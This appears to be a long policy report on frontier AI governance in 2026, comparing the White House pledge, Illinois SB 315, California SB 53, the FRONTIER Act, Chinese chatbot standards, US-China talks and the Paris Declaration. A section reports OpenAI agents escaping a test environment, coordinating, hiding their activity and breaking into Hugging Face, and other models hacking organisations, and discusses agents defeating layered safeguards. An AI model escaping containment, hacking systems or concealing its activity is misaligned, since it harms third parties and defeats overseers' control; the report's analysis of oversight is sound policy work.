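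Supporting outside evaluation was a change for the administration. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had called such assessments "pseudoscience", and officials distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Eastland reports both objections in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* and notes that some evaluators had already met with CAISI.

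Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise whether it hired a lenient auditor for a week or gave a strict one full access for a year. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

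### What California and Illinois require

The table compares the pledge with two state laws and the main federal bill.

| | White House pledge | California's SB 53 | Illinois's SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed, with no legal force | Law | Law, with most duties starting in 2028 | Bill in the House of Representatives |
| Outside checks | Recommended | Not compulsory | Independent audit every year | Review by licensed organisations |
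| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours |

California passed the first of the state laws, SB 53, in September 2025. It lets frontier developers decide how to manage risk but requires them to disclose what they do, and it gives the government some means to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, supports this approach because disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for later laws, whereas acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. The report also concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

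Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure to independent verification. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the heaviest duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

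From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether the developer has complied with the law, including by following its published safety framework. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to unredacted versions of what the company publishes and bars payment that depends on the result. It also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The definitions do not specify whether a business partnership counts as a financial interest. If it does, Anthropic could not use Accenture for this audit while another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products.

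The audit is stricter than anything in the pledge, but developers still set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, as they do under the EU's Code.

TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Both have a point. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which grew out of financial auditing and do not cover how to check whether a monitor can catch a deceptive agent. But developers and auditors have until 2028 to agree on methods, and a legal duty gives them a reason to do so.

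Illinois's penalties may be too small to make developers comply. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit, which would check a company's records as well as its statements, costs at least $1 million, so a developer might save nothing by complying in the first year. Bad publicity and the higher penalties for later violations might still persuade it to comply. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine is roughly 200 times Illinois's.

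Some serious incidents may also fall outside the Illinois law. The bill's text requires developers to report three kinds of incident: loss of control that causes death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and deception by a model that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone, so a similar break-in would probably be reportable only if the models had deceived OpenAI in this way. The federal definition of a control incident fits the break-in better, but reporting under the October practices is voluntary.

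Businesses that buy AI could also benefit from the audits. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* advises them to negotiate for audit summaries and prompt notice of incidents. A hiring software vendor could use a summary to learn whether the developer of the model it uses follows its own security rules. The vendor would still have to test its product for bias, because SB 315 does not cover discrimination.

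### Attempts to override the states

The industry first hoped Congress would stop states from writing such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

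None of these measures repealed a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can do so alone. Political pressure may have been more effective. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a law similar to California's. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate. Fiefia plans to try again in 2027.

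Colorado's law on high-risk AI, which covered employment, would have mattered more to the hiring vendor than SB 315 does. The Justice Department and xAI sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

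The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. A new Commerce Department official would license independent organisations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that neither the pledge nor SB 315 provides. In return, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the bill to bring frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

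In November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan revised her plan to make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws survive. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may proceed without him. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the new Congress meets in January.

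Under a federal minimum, courts or officials would have to decide whether state or federal law is more protective. For example, Illinois might require a broad audit once a year while federal law required a narrower check every month. The annual audit could cover more of the company, but the monthly check would reveal a sudden change sooner.

### The case against regulation, and the replies

The administration argues that the United States leads in AI because it has refused to impose what the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls "overly burdensome regulation". *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump presented his order against state laws as a way to keep pace with China. If rules slowed American developers but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead and its influence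 over how others use AI.

The industry adds that companies cannot easily follow fifty sets of rules. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions.

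The complaint that state rules conflict is fairly weak for frontier developers. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and a developer could meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest. Small firms are largely exempt. The complaint is stronger for applications. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, says in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that states may define AI products differently and that compliance costs could drive smaller businesses out of some states.

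Competition with China is a stronger argument against some rules than others. SB 315 requires developers to publish documents, report incidents and pay auditors, but it does not let Illinois block a model. These requirements seem unlikely to make a company with $500 million in revenue lose its lead. The argument is stronger against the FRONTIER Act, because its power to suspend development could cause a real delay.

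Critics reply that voluntary promises are weakest when a company has the most to lose by keeping them. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, told the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability as well as regulation, because the public bears many of the consequences of developers' risky decisions.

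OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, so the dispute is not simply between industry and its critics. The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0. Its supporters also hope it will have an effect beyond the state. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's people but 40% of its AI market. People in other states and countries can also read the safety frameworks that developers publish for Illinois.

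### Writing the methods, refusing the duties

CAISI's instructions are to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and to help ensure American dominance of international standards. These aims are compatible as long as international texts, like the Network's guidance, cover only methods.

The United States has several advantages in writing such texts. It had a draft ready when the Network needed one, ANSI runs the secretariat of the ISO and IEC committee on AI, and many of the models that other countries want to test come from American companies. NIST also credits CAISI with founding the Network, although the centre had another name at the time. But influence also depends on taking part, and the United States stayed out of the Network's 2025 exercise on agents, leaving Britain and Singapore to lead it.

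The US government cannot control how others use a method once it is international. European officials could use the Network's guidance to judge whether a developer's evaluations are good enough. The Illinois bill requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices into their safety frameworks. In 2028, an auditor in Illinois could therefore ask OpenAI how it uses testing advice that began as a voluntary federal draft.

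## China's standards and its talks with Washington

The Trump administration defends light regulation as a way to stay ahead of China, but Chinese companies have had to register public chatbots with their government since 2023. China is not a member of the Network of government institutes and has developed most of its tests separately.

### Who sets the standards

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates chatbots and other online services, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) supervises the agency that issues national standards. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy, is also active in AI policy. KBC's *China releases guidelines for AI metrology capacity building* reports that SAMR and the NDRC have issued a joint guideline on AI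 metrology, the science of measuring AI, which covers technical standards and a market for measurement services. The United States has given similar work to a similar body, NIST, a measurement agency that runs the country's testing centre.

Technical committees write China's standards. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity, wrote the test for chatbots. A subcommittee of TC28 follows the work of SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

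The China AI Safety and Development Association represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. Formed in February 2025, it is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It could agree on a test method with Britain's AISI, but it could not make the CAC accept the results because it is not a regulator.

### The chatbot test

A company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file its service with the CAC if the service could influence public opinion. The company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003, that explains how to do the assessment. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025.

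TC260-003 lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, ethnic discrimination, theft of trade secrets and unreliable medical information. Its main thresholds are numerical.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
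| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer, many on sensitive subjects | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last check stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question about Chinese politics or history.

Under China's standard, a chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Singapore's Litmus service has a higher default threshold of 95% safe answers, but the two figures are not comparable. An answer about Taiwan's status that a Singaporean grader would accept might count as a failure in Beijing. A high overall score can also hide a serious weakness. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a company's test bank concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The chatbot could answer all 25 badly and still pass if it did well on the rest.

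The filing rules do not cover AI that a company uses only internally. A company would therefore probably not need to file a hiring tool that only recruiters see, but it might need to file a public chatbot on a jobs website. China's data-protection law separately requires automated decisions about people to be fair.

The government added a policy on AI agents in May 2026. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as healthcare will have mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The authorities also plan to give agents digital IDs to make them traceable. The report does not mention any test scores that agents must reach.

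### Frontier models and the next law

The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier developer's safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Its first edition, from July 2025, covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It uses two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment.

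The first edition defined these lines mostly by describing dangerous abilities and scenarios, so a developer has to decide which tests show that a model has crossed one, much as American developers do under their own frameworks. The document is voluntary, and a second edition followed in July 2026. China's main frontier document leaves more to judgement than its rules on what a chatbot may say, which set precise thresholds.

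Binding rules for frontier models may follow. In May, a deputy justice minister named comprehensive AI legislation as a priority for 2026, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said the government would speed up this legislation and write safety standards and ethical guidance covering AI from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn* reports that developers would have to be open about safety risks, incidents and security flaws. They would get transition periods, and each industry would have a scheme for trying out products under supervision.

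Wang announced a plan for standards that cover a model's whole life cycle. These could apply during internal testing, which the EU's AI Act may not cover, but their effect will depend on what they require. Wang also called for countries to share information about security flaws and cooperate on responding to risks.

### A world body and a seat at ISO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). That is nearly three times the Network's membership. The organisation's purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, which is a much broader task than measuring models. It could help train testers in countries that have no institute, but so far it has not published a test method.

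China has more direct influence on testing through its vote in SC 42, and laboratories in Shanghai and London could eventually use the same ISO test. It has no say in the guidance the Network publishes, but can read it. Excluding China from the Network therefore does little to keep these methods from Chinese developers, but it prevents Chinese institutes from comparing results with members and helping to find out why they differ.

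### Measuring countries' readiness

Researchers from China and other countries already work together outside government. A November report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event run by China's internet regulator, includes an index of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent, and from foreign organisations including BSI and the French non-profit SaferAI.

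The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They used the answers to grade each country from S (the highest) to D on 22 indicators, but did not combine the grades into overall scores or a ranking. The table shows how often countries received an S or A, which they treat as a sign of relatively stable arrangements.

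| Area | Share of grades that were S or A | Weakest indicator, with number of countries at S or A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions | 51% | Resources and ability to carry out policy (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| International cooperation and training | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification | 36% | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
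| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Limiting risks when AI is deployed (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The thirteen high-income countries, including the United States and Britain, did better overall than the other eleven. China is one of the eight upper-middle-income countries, which the report describes as weaker on accountability and international cooperation.

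The index's scoring rules affect how well different political systems do. To get an S for its laws, a country needs binding AI rules that apply across sectors, among other things. Rules issued by a ministry count, so China can meet this condition before it passes a comprehensive AI law. The United States has no such federal law, but state laws can help it reach an A. Counting both seems reasonable, since both bind companies. The index does not simply favour its Chinese hosts, because China's absence from the Network can count against it on the four of 130 questions that list the Network's membership or announcements as the source.

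A more serious limitation is that most of the questions are about whether an arrangement exists, not how well it works. A country that makes companies run a poor safety test before release could get the same "yes" as one that requires a good test. Secretive governments may also do worse than they deserve, because a "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence.

### Writing down how a model should behave

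A second November paper, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026), covers model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they intend their models to behave. Its fifteen authors include Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, who also contributed to the readiness report. The paper proposes a taxonomy of specifications, explains how to write one and put it into practice, identifies eight open problems, and makes recommendations to companies, governments and researchers.

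Testing models against their developers' published specifications may be easier to agree on than a list of forbidden answers. Suppose a Chinese developer and an American one both promise in their specifications that their agents will ask before spending a user's money. Testers in either country could check both promises with the same tasks. The two specifications could still differ on political speech, and a buyer abroad could read them to find out how. But a specification describes only what the developer considers good behaviour, so a model could follow it perfectly and still be dangerous if the developer had left out an important risk.

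### The talks of 2026

The two governments began discussing AI incidents shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. Economic officials met in New York on 20 September and considered a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the risks they discussed included uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

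Trump and Xi met on 24 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, while Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical official texts, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one "AI". China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

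The quoted texts did not mention testing. Trump also told reporters he did not want to share American technology, because the United States was at least a year ahead. "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected them to discuss how to keep humans in charge of the technology. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was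 due on 27 November. No shared test or exchanged method had become public by early December.

Bessent later said the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in any military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

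EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements about the incident channel also did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If an American developer's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese company's computers without causing much damage, this could count as a control incident under the October guidance from US agencies. But Washington might not consider it serious enough to call Beijing. If the Chinese company then found the agent, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack. A shared definition of a serious incident would reduce that danger, and the two countries could agree on one without revealing how their models work.

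### Should China join shared tests?

The case for including China is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, such as those from DeepSeek and Z.ai. America's testing centre can examine these models after release, but the developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied, so it is then too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading. The rest of the world therefore depends partly on the tests Chinese developers carry out before release, and has an interest in making those tests good.

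The main objection is that a serious test contains the kind of weapons questions and attack prompts Canada's institute wants evaluators to keep secret. A Chinese developer could also train its model on the questions and make it look safer than it is. TechRadar notes that American officials already worry about reports that attackers have used Chinese AI tools. Bessent also wants American laboratories to keep their lead. China has reasons for distrust too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

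These concerns apply to some tests more than others. The office tasks that Singapore and Korea used in June measured whether agents leaked confidential information, and contained nothing about weapons. An American and a Chinese institute could run the same tasks on a Chinese model that both had downloaded. Neither would have to hand over a model or secret information, and each would learn whether the other could run a test competently. The World Internet Conference report similarly recommends starting with exchanges of methods and joint evaluations, and only later exploring whether countries could accept one another's results.

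Tests of dangerous abilities would be much harder to share. Each country could keep its own questions and report only the results, as members of the Network may also have to do for their most sensitive tests. But if a Chinese institute reported that a model had failed to plan a cyberattack, American officials could not judge how hard the testers had tried to make it succeed without seeing the prompts, which are part of what each country wants to protect.

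## The New York and Paris declarations

While the United States and China arranged talks with each other, other governments looked for a common approach through the G7, the United Nations and a meeting in Paris. They already had one shared way of questioning developers, which grew out of the Hiroshima process that the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency.

### What developers tell the OECD

In October 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which developers explain how they follow the code. Its seven parts cover subjects such as evaluating risks, security, handling incidents and labelling AI-generated content. The OECD's first analysis, later that year, covered reports from 20 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as much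 smaller firms.

The answers are hard to compare because developers write most of them in their own words and the OECD does not verify them. If one developer writes that ten outside experts attacked its model for three weeks, and another that it "regularly works with external specialists", a reader cannot tell which company tested its model harder. A form with fields for the number of testers, their access and their time would make this clear. AEF-1's disclosure form already shows how much time an outside evaluator had.

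The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 did little to change this. Its main result on evaluation was a voluntary commitment by frontier developers to strengthen testing in different languages and cultural settings. The Network of government institutes had begun such testing a year earlier.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The subject became more urgent in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The agents worked together, left notes for one another and tried to hide their activity. OpenAI confirmed in September that software built on its models had targeted another website before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times' *Singapore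 joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

These incidents gave the governments of countries without a frontier developer a direct interest in how developers run their tests. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can reach a company's computers in Oslo or Nairobi, but the Norwegian and Kenyan governments have no say in how the laboratory contains it.

In a report published on 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons from the break-in. Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports the panel's warning that, on current trends, agents could become advanced enough to understand their developers' safety limits and find ways around them. The panel also found that basic cybersecurity measures had been neglected. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the break-in entirely on this neglect, telling CNBC the same day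 that the company's management was responsible, not a group of AI agents.

Bessent's point is a good reason to examine developers as well as models, but better management would not remove the danger the panel described. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power: limits on agents' tools, activity logs, monitoring, and a way to cut off an agent that behaves dangerously.

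If three layers each stopped 90% of dangerous actions and failed independently, only one dangerous action in a thousand would get past all three (0.1³ = 0.001). But an agent that understood the safeguards might defeat several of them in the same way, which would make the true figure much higher. An evaluator would therefore have to test the layers together.

### The Call for Control

On the day of the panel's report, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a short joint statement. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

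- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

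The leaders addressed the word "mandatory" to companies, but only governments can force an unwilling company to test, and the leaders did not promise to do so. A company can require its own staff to run tests and drop the requirement later. Zaobao described the statement as a call for binding safety measures, which goes further than the text. Hindustan Times (2026) more accurately notes that the statement is not binding regulation, sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

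The leaders also did not ask companies to slow development, though the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for this earlier that month.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors check countries' nuclear material against treaty obligations, and they can weigh and count much of it. An AI agency's members would first have to agree on which ability to measure and how. If the agency had to convene states whenever an agent completed half of a set of tasks, whether they met could depend on which laboratory ran the test, as the June test by Singapore and Korea showed.

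### Who signed, and what followed

The official launch list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Two of the names are from Finland, which may be why press counts differ. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), for example, gives a count of 21 countries. The list included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on it. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

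Only five of the Network's ten members were on the launch list: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Several governments that were already testing models together had therefore not joined a request for common standards. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that the absentees may have wanted to lead their own initiative rather than sign someone else's. This explanation fits France, which had asked for a UN Security Council meeting on AI, and Britain, which preferred to work through the G20, but not the United States, which told the UN that it rejected global governance of AI.

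At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that countries start with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for reporting serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. The ban would be the easiest to agree on but hard to verify, because a government would need to know what others were asking their models to do. Common tests would require less trust, at least for models that anyone can download.

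Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, notes that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use frontier AI rather than develop it. Many analysts therefore doubted that a standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese support.

Støre and Stubb held an online meeting on 28 October to discuss the next steps. Leaders from 31 countries took part, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most concrete proposal, a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) explains that participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to record about each. They would then test secure ways to exchange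 reports before deciding whether a wider scheme could work.

Wong wants reports from governments and businesses that use AI as well as from developers. For example, if the hiring tool nearly sent one applicant's details to another and a recruiter stopped it, the developer of the underlying model might never find out. Other employers could learn from a report, as airlines learn from near misses. But careful firms would probably file the most reports under a voluntary scheme, so a country with many reports would not necessarily have more dangerous AI. Finland and Norway promised further talks between experts but set no timetable and did not say the pilot would go ahead.

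### The Paris signatories

President Emmanuel Macron held the next meeting on 9 November at the Élysée Palace, with about 50 participants, many by video. This time, companies and governments signed the same text. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration in which companies committed to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That somewhat overstates its novelty, since sixteen companies had made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

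Lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six governments and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Her list omits Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, which all took part in the meeting. The Dutch list may include participants that did not sign, or the early reports may have missed some signatures. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser. The table uses the two official lists.

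| | Call for Control, launch list | Paris Declaration, Dutch list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governments that signed both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Other governments | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |
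| Companies | None; only political leaders signed | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris. Bessent took part in the discussions, though, and Google and Meta had accepted the principle of outside evaluation in the White House pledge six weeks earlier. Their absence from the list of signatories therefore does not show that they oppose independent testing. The European Commission did not sign either, although it has more legal power over frontier models than any government that did.

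The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for the US government's absence, because these companies can publish their test results in an agreed format without its permission. No Chinese developer signed, so the declaration has no similar reach in China.

### What the signatories promised

The declaration is not legally binding, and none of its clauses has a deadline. In some clauses the signatories make commitments, while in others they only recognise that something is important.

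| Subject | Strength of the wording | Who should act | Main qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Commitment | Policymakers, researchers and developers | It should build on existing frameworks |
| Results in a standard format | Agreement to publish | All signatories | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Shared public repository | Agreement to create | All signatories | The contents are only suggestions |
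| Compliance with safety standards | Commitment | All signatories | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Disclosure of abilities, limitations and known risks | Commitment | Developers | None |
| Independent evaluation of models | Commitment to support it | Developers | "Where appropriate", and consistent with existing arrangements |
| Ways to shut models down | Commitment | Developers | Only operations "within their control" |
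| Real-time monitoring and internal red-teaming | Recognition of their importance | Developers | No specific duty |
| Incident reporting and early warning | General commitment; recognition of the value of better arrangements | Policymakers, researchers and developers | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Recognition of the need for clarity | Policymakers | No promise of a law |
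| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Commitment | Policymakers | Concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The common framework would include technical standards, tools and methods for testing. It would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control. The signatories recognise that the Network can help make methods and results comparable, but they do not put it or anyone else in charge. No signatory would therefore be clearly responsible if the framework did not exist in a year's time.

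Publishing results in a standard format is probably the most useful promise for people outside the companies. Two developers might each report that their model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, even though one gave its model a single attempt with safeguards on and the other allowed ten attempts with safeguards off. The first model may well be more dangerous. A good format would require developers to report these conditions, but the OECD's open questions do not guarantee that they will.

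The repository's usefulness depends on what counts as sensitive, and the signatories do not say who decides. Evaluators most often keep their test questions secret when testing for the dangers the signatories chose to focus on. A developer could usually publish a score and the test conditions without revealing the questions, and a repository of such scores would still be useful. If developers also withheld the scores, the repository would contain little about the most serious risks.

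The same repository could hold testing tools and red-teaming methods, which would help a country without its own institute test models that anyone can download. But the declaration does not name a host or a funding source for the repository.

The clause on safety standards has some of the strongest wording. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous standards, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent outside evaluation. But companies can comply only with standards that exist, and while the EU has a detailed code for frontier models, the US government has mostly published voluntary advice. Authorities may also "recognise" standards that they did not write. Canada could, for instance, recognise a British testing standard. The declaration does not require this, but it would be a step towards mutual recognition.

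Developers weakened the requirement for outside evaluation in their own list of commitments. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI could argue that giving SecureBio four days with Astra was an existing arrangement. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a minor update does not need the same scrutiny as a new frontier model. The EU's Code describes when a developer may skip outside testing, while under the Paris text developers can decide for themselves.

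### Applying the text to the break-in

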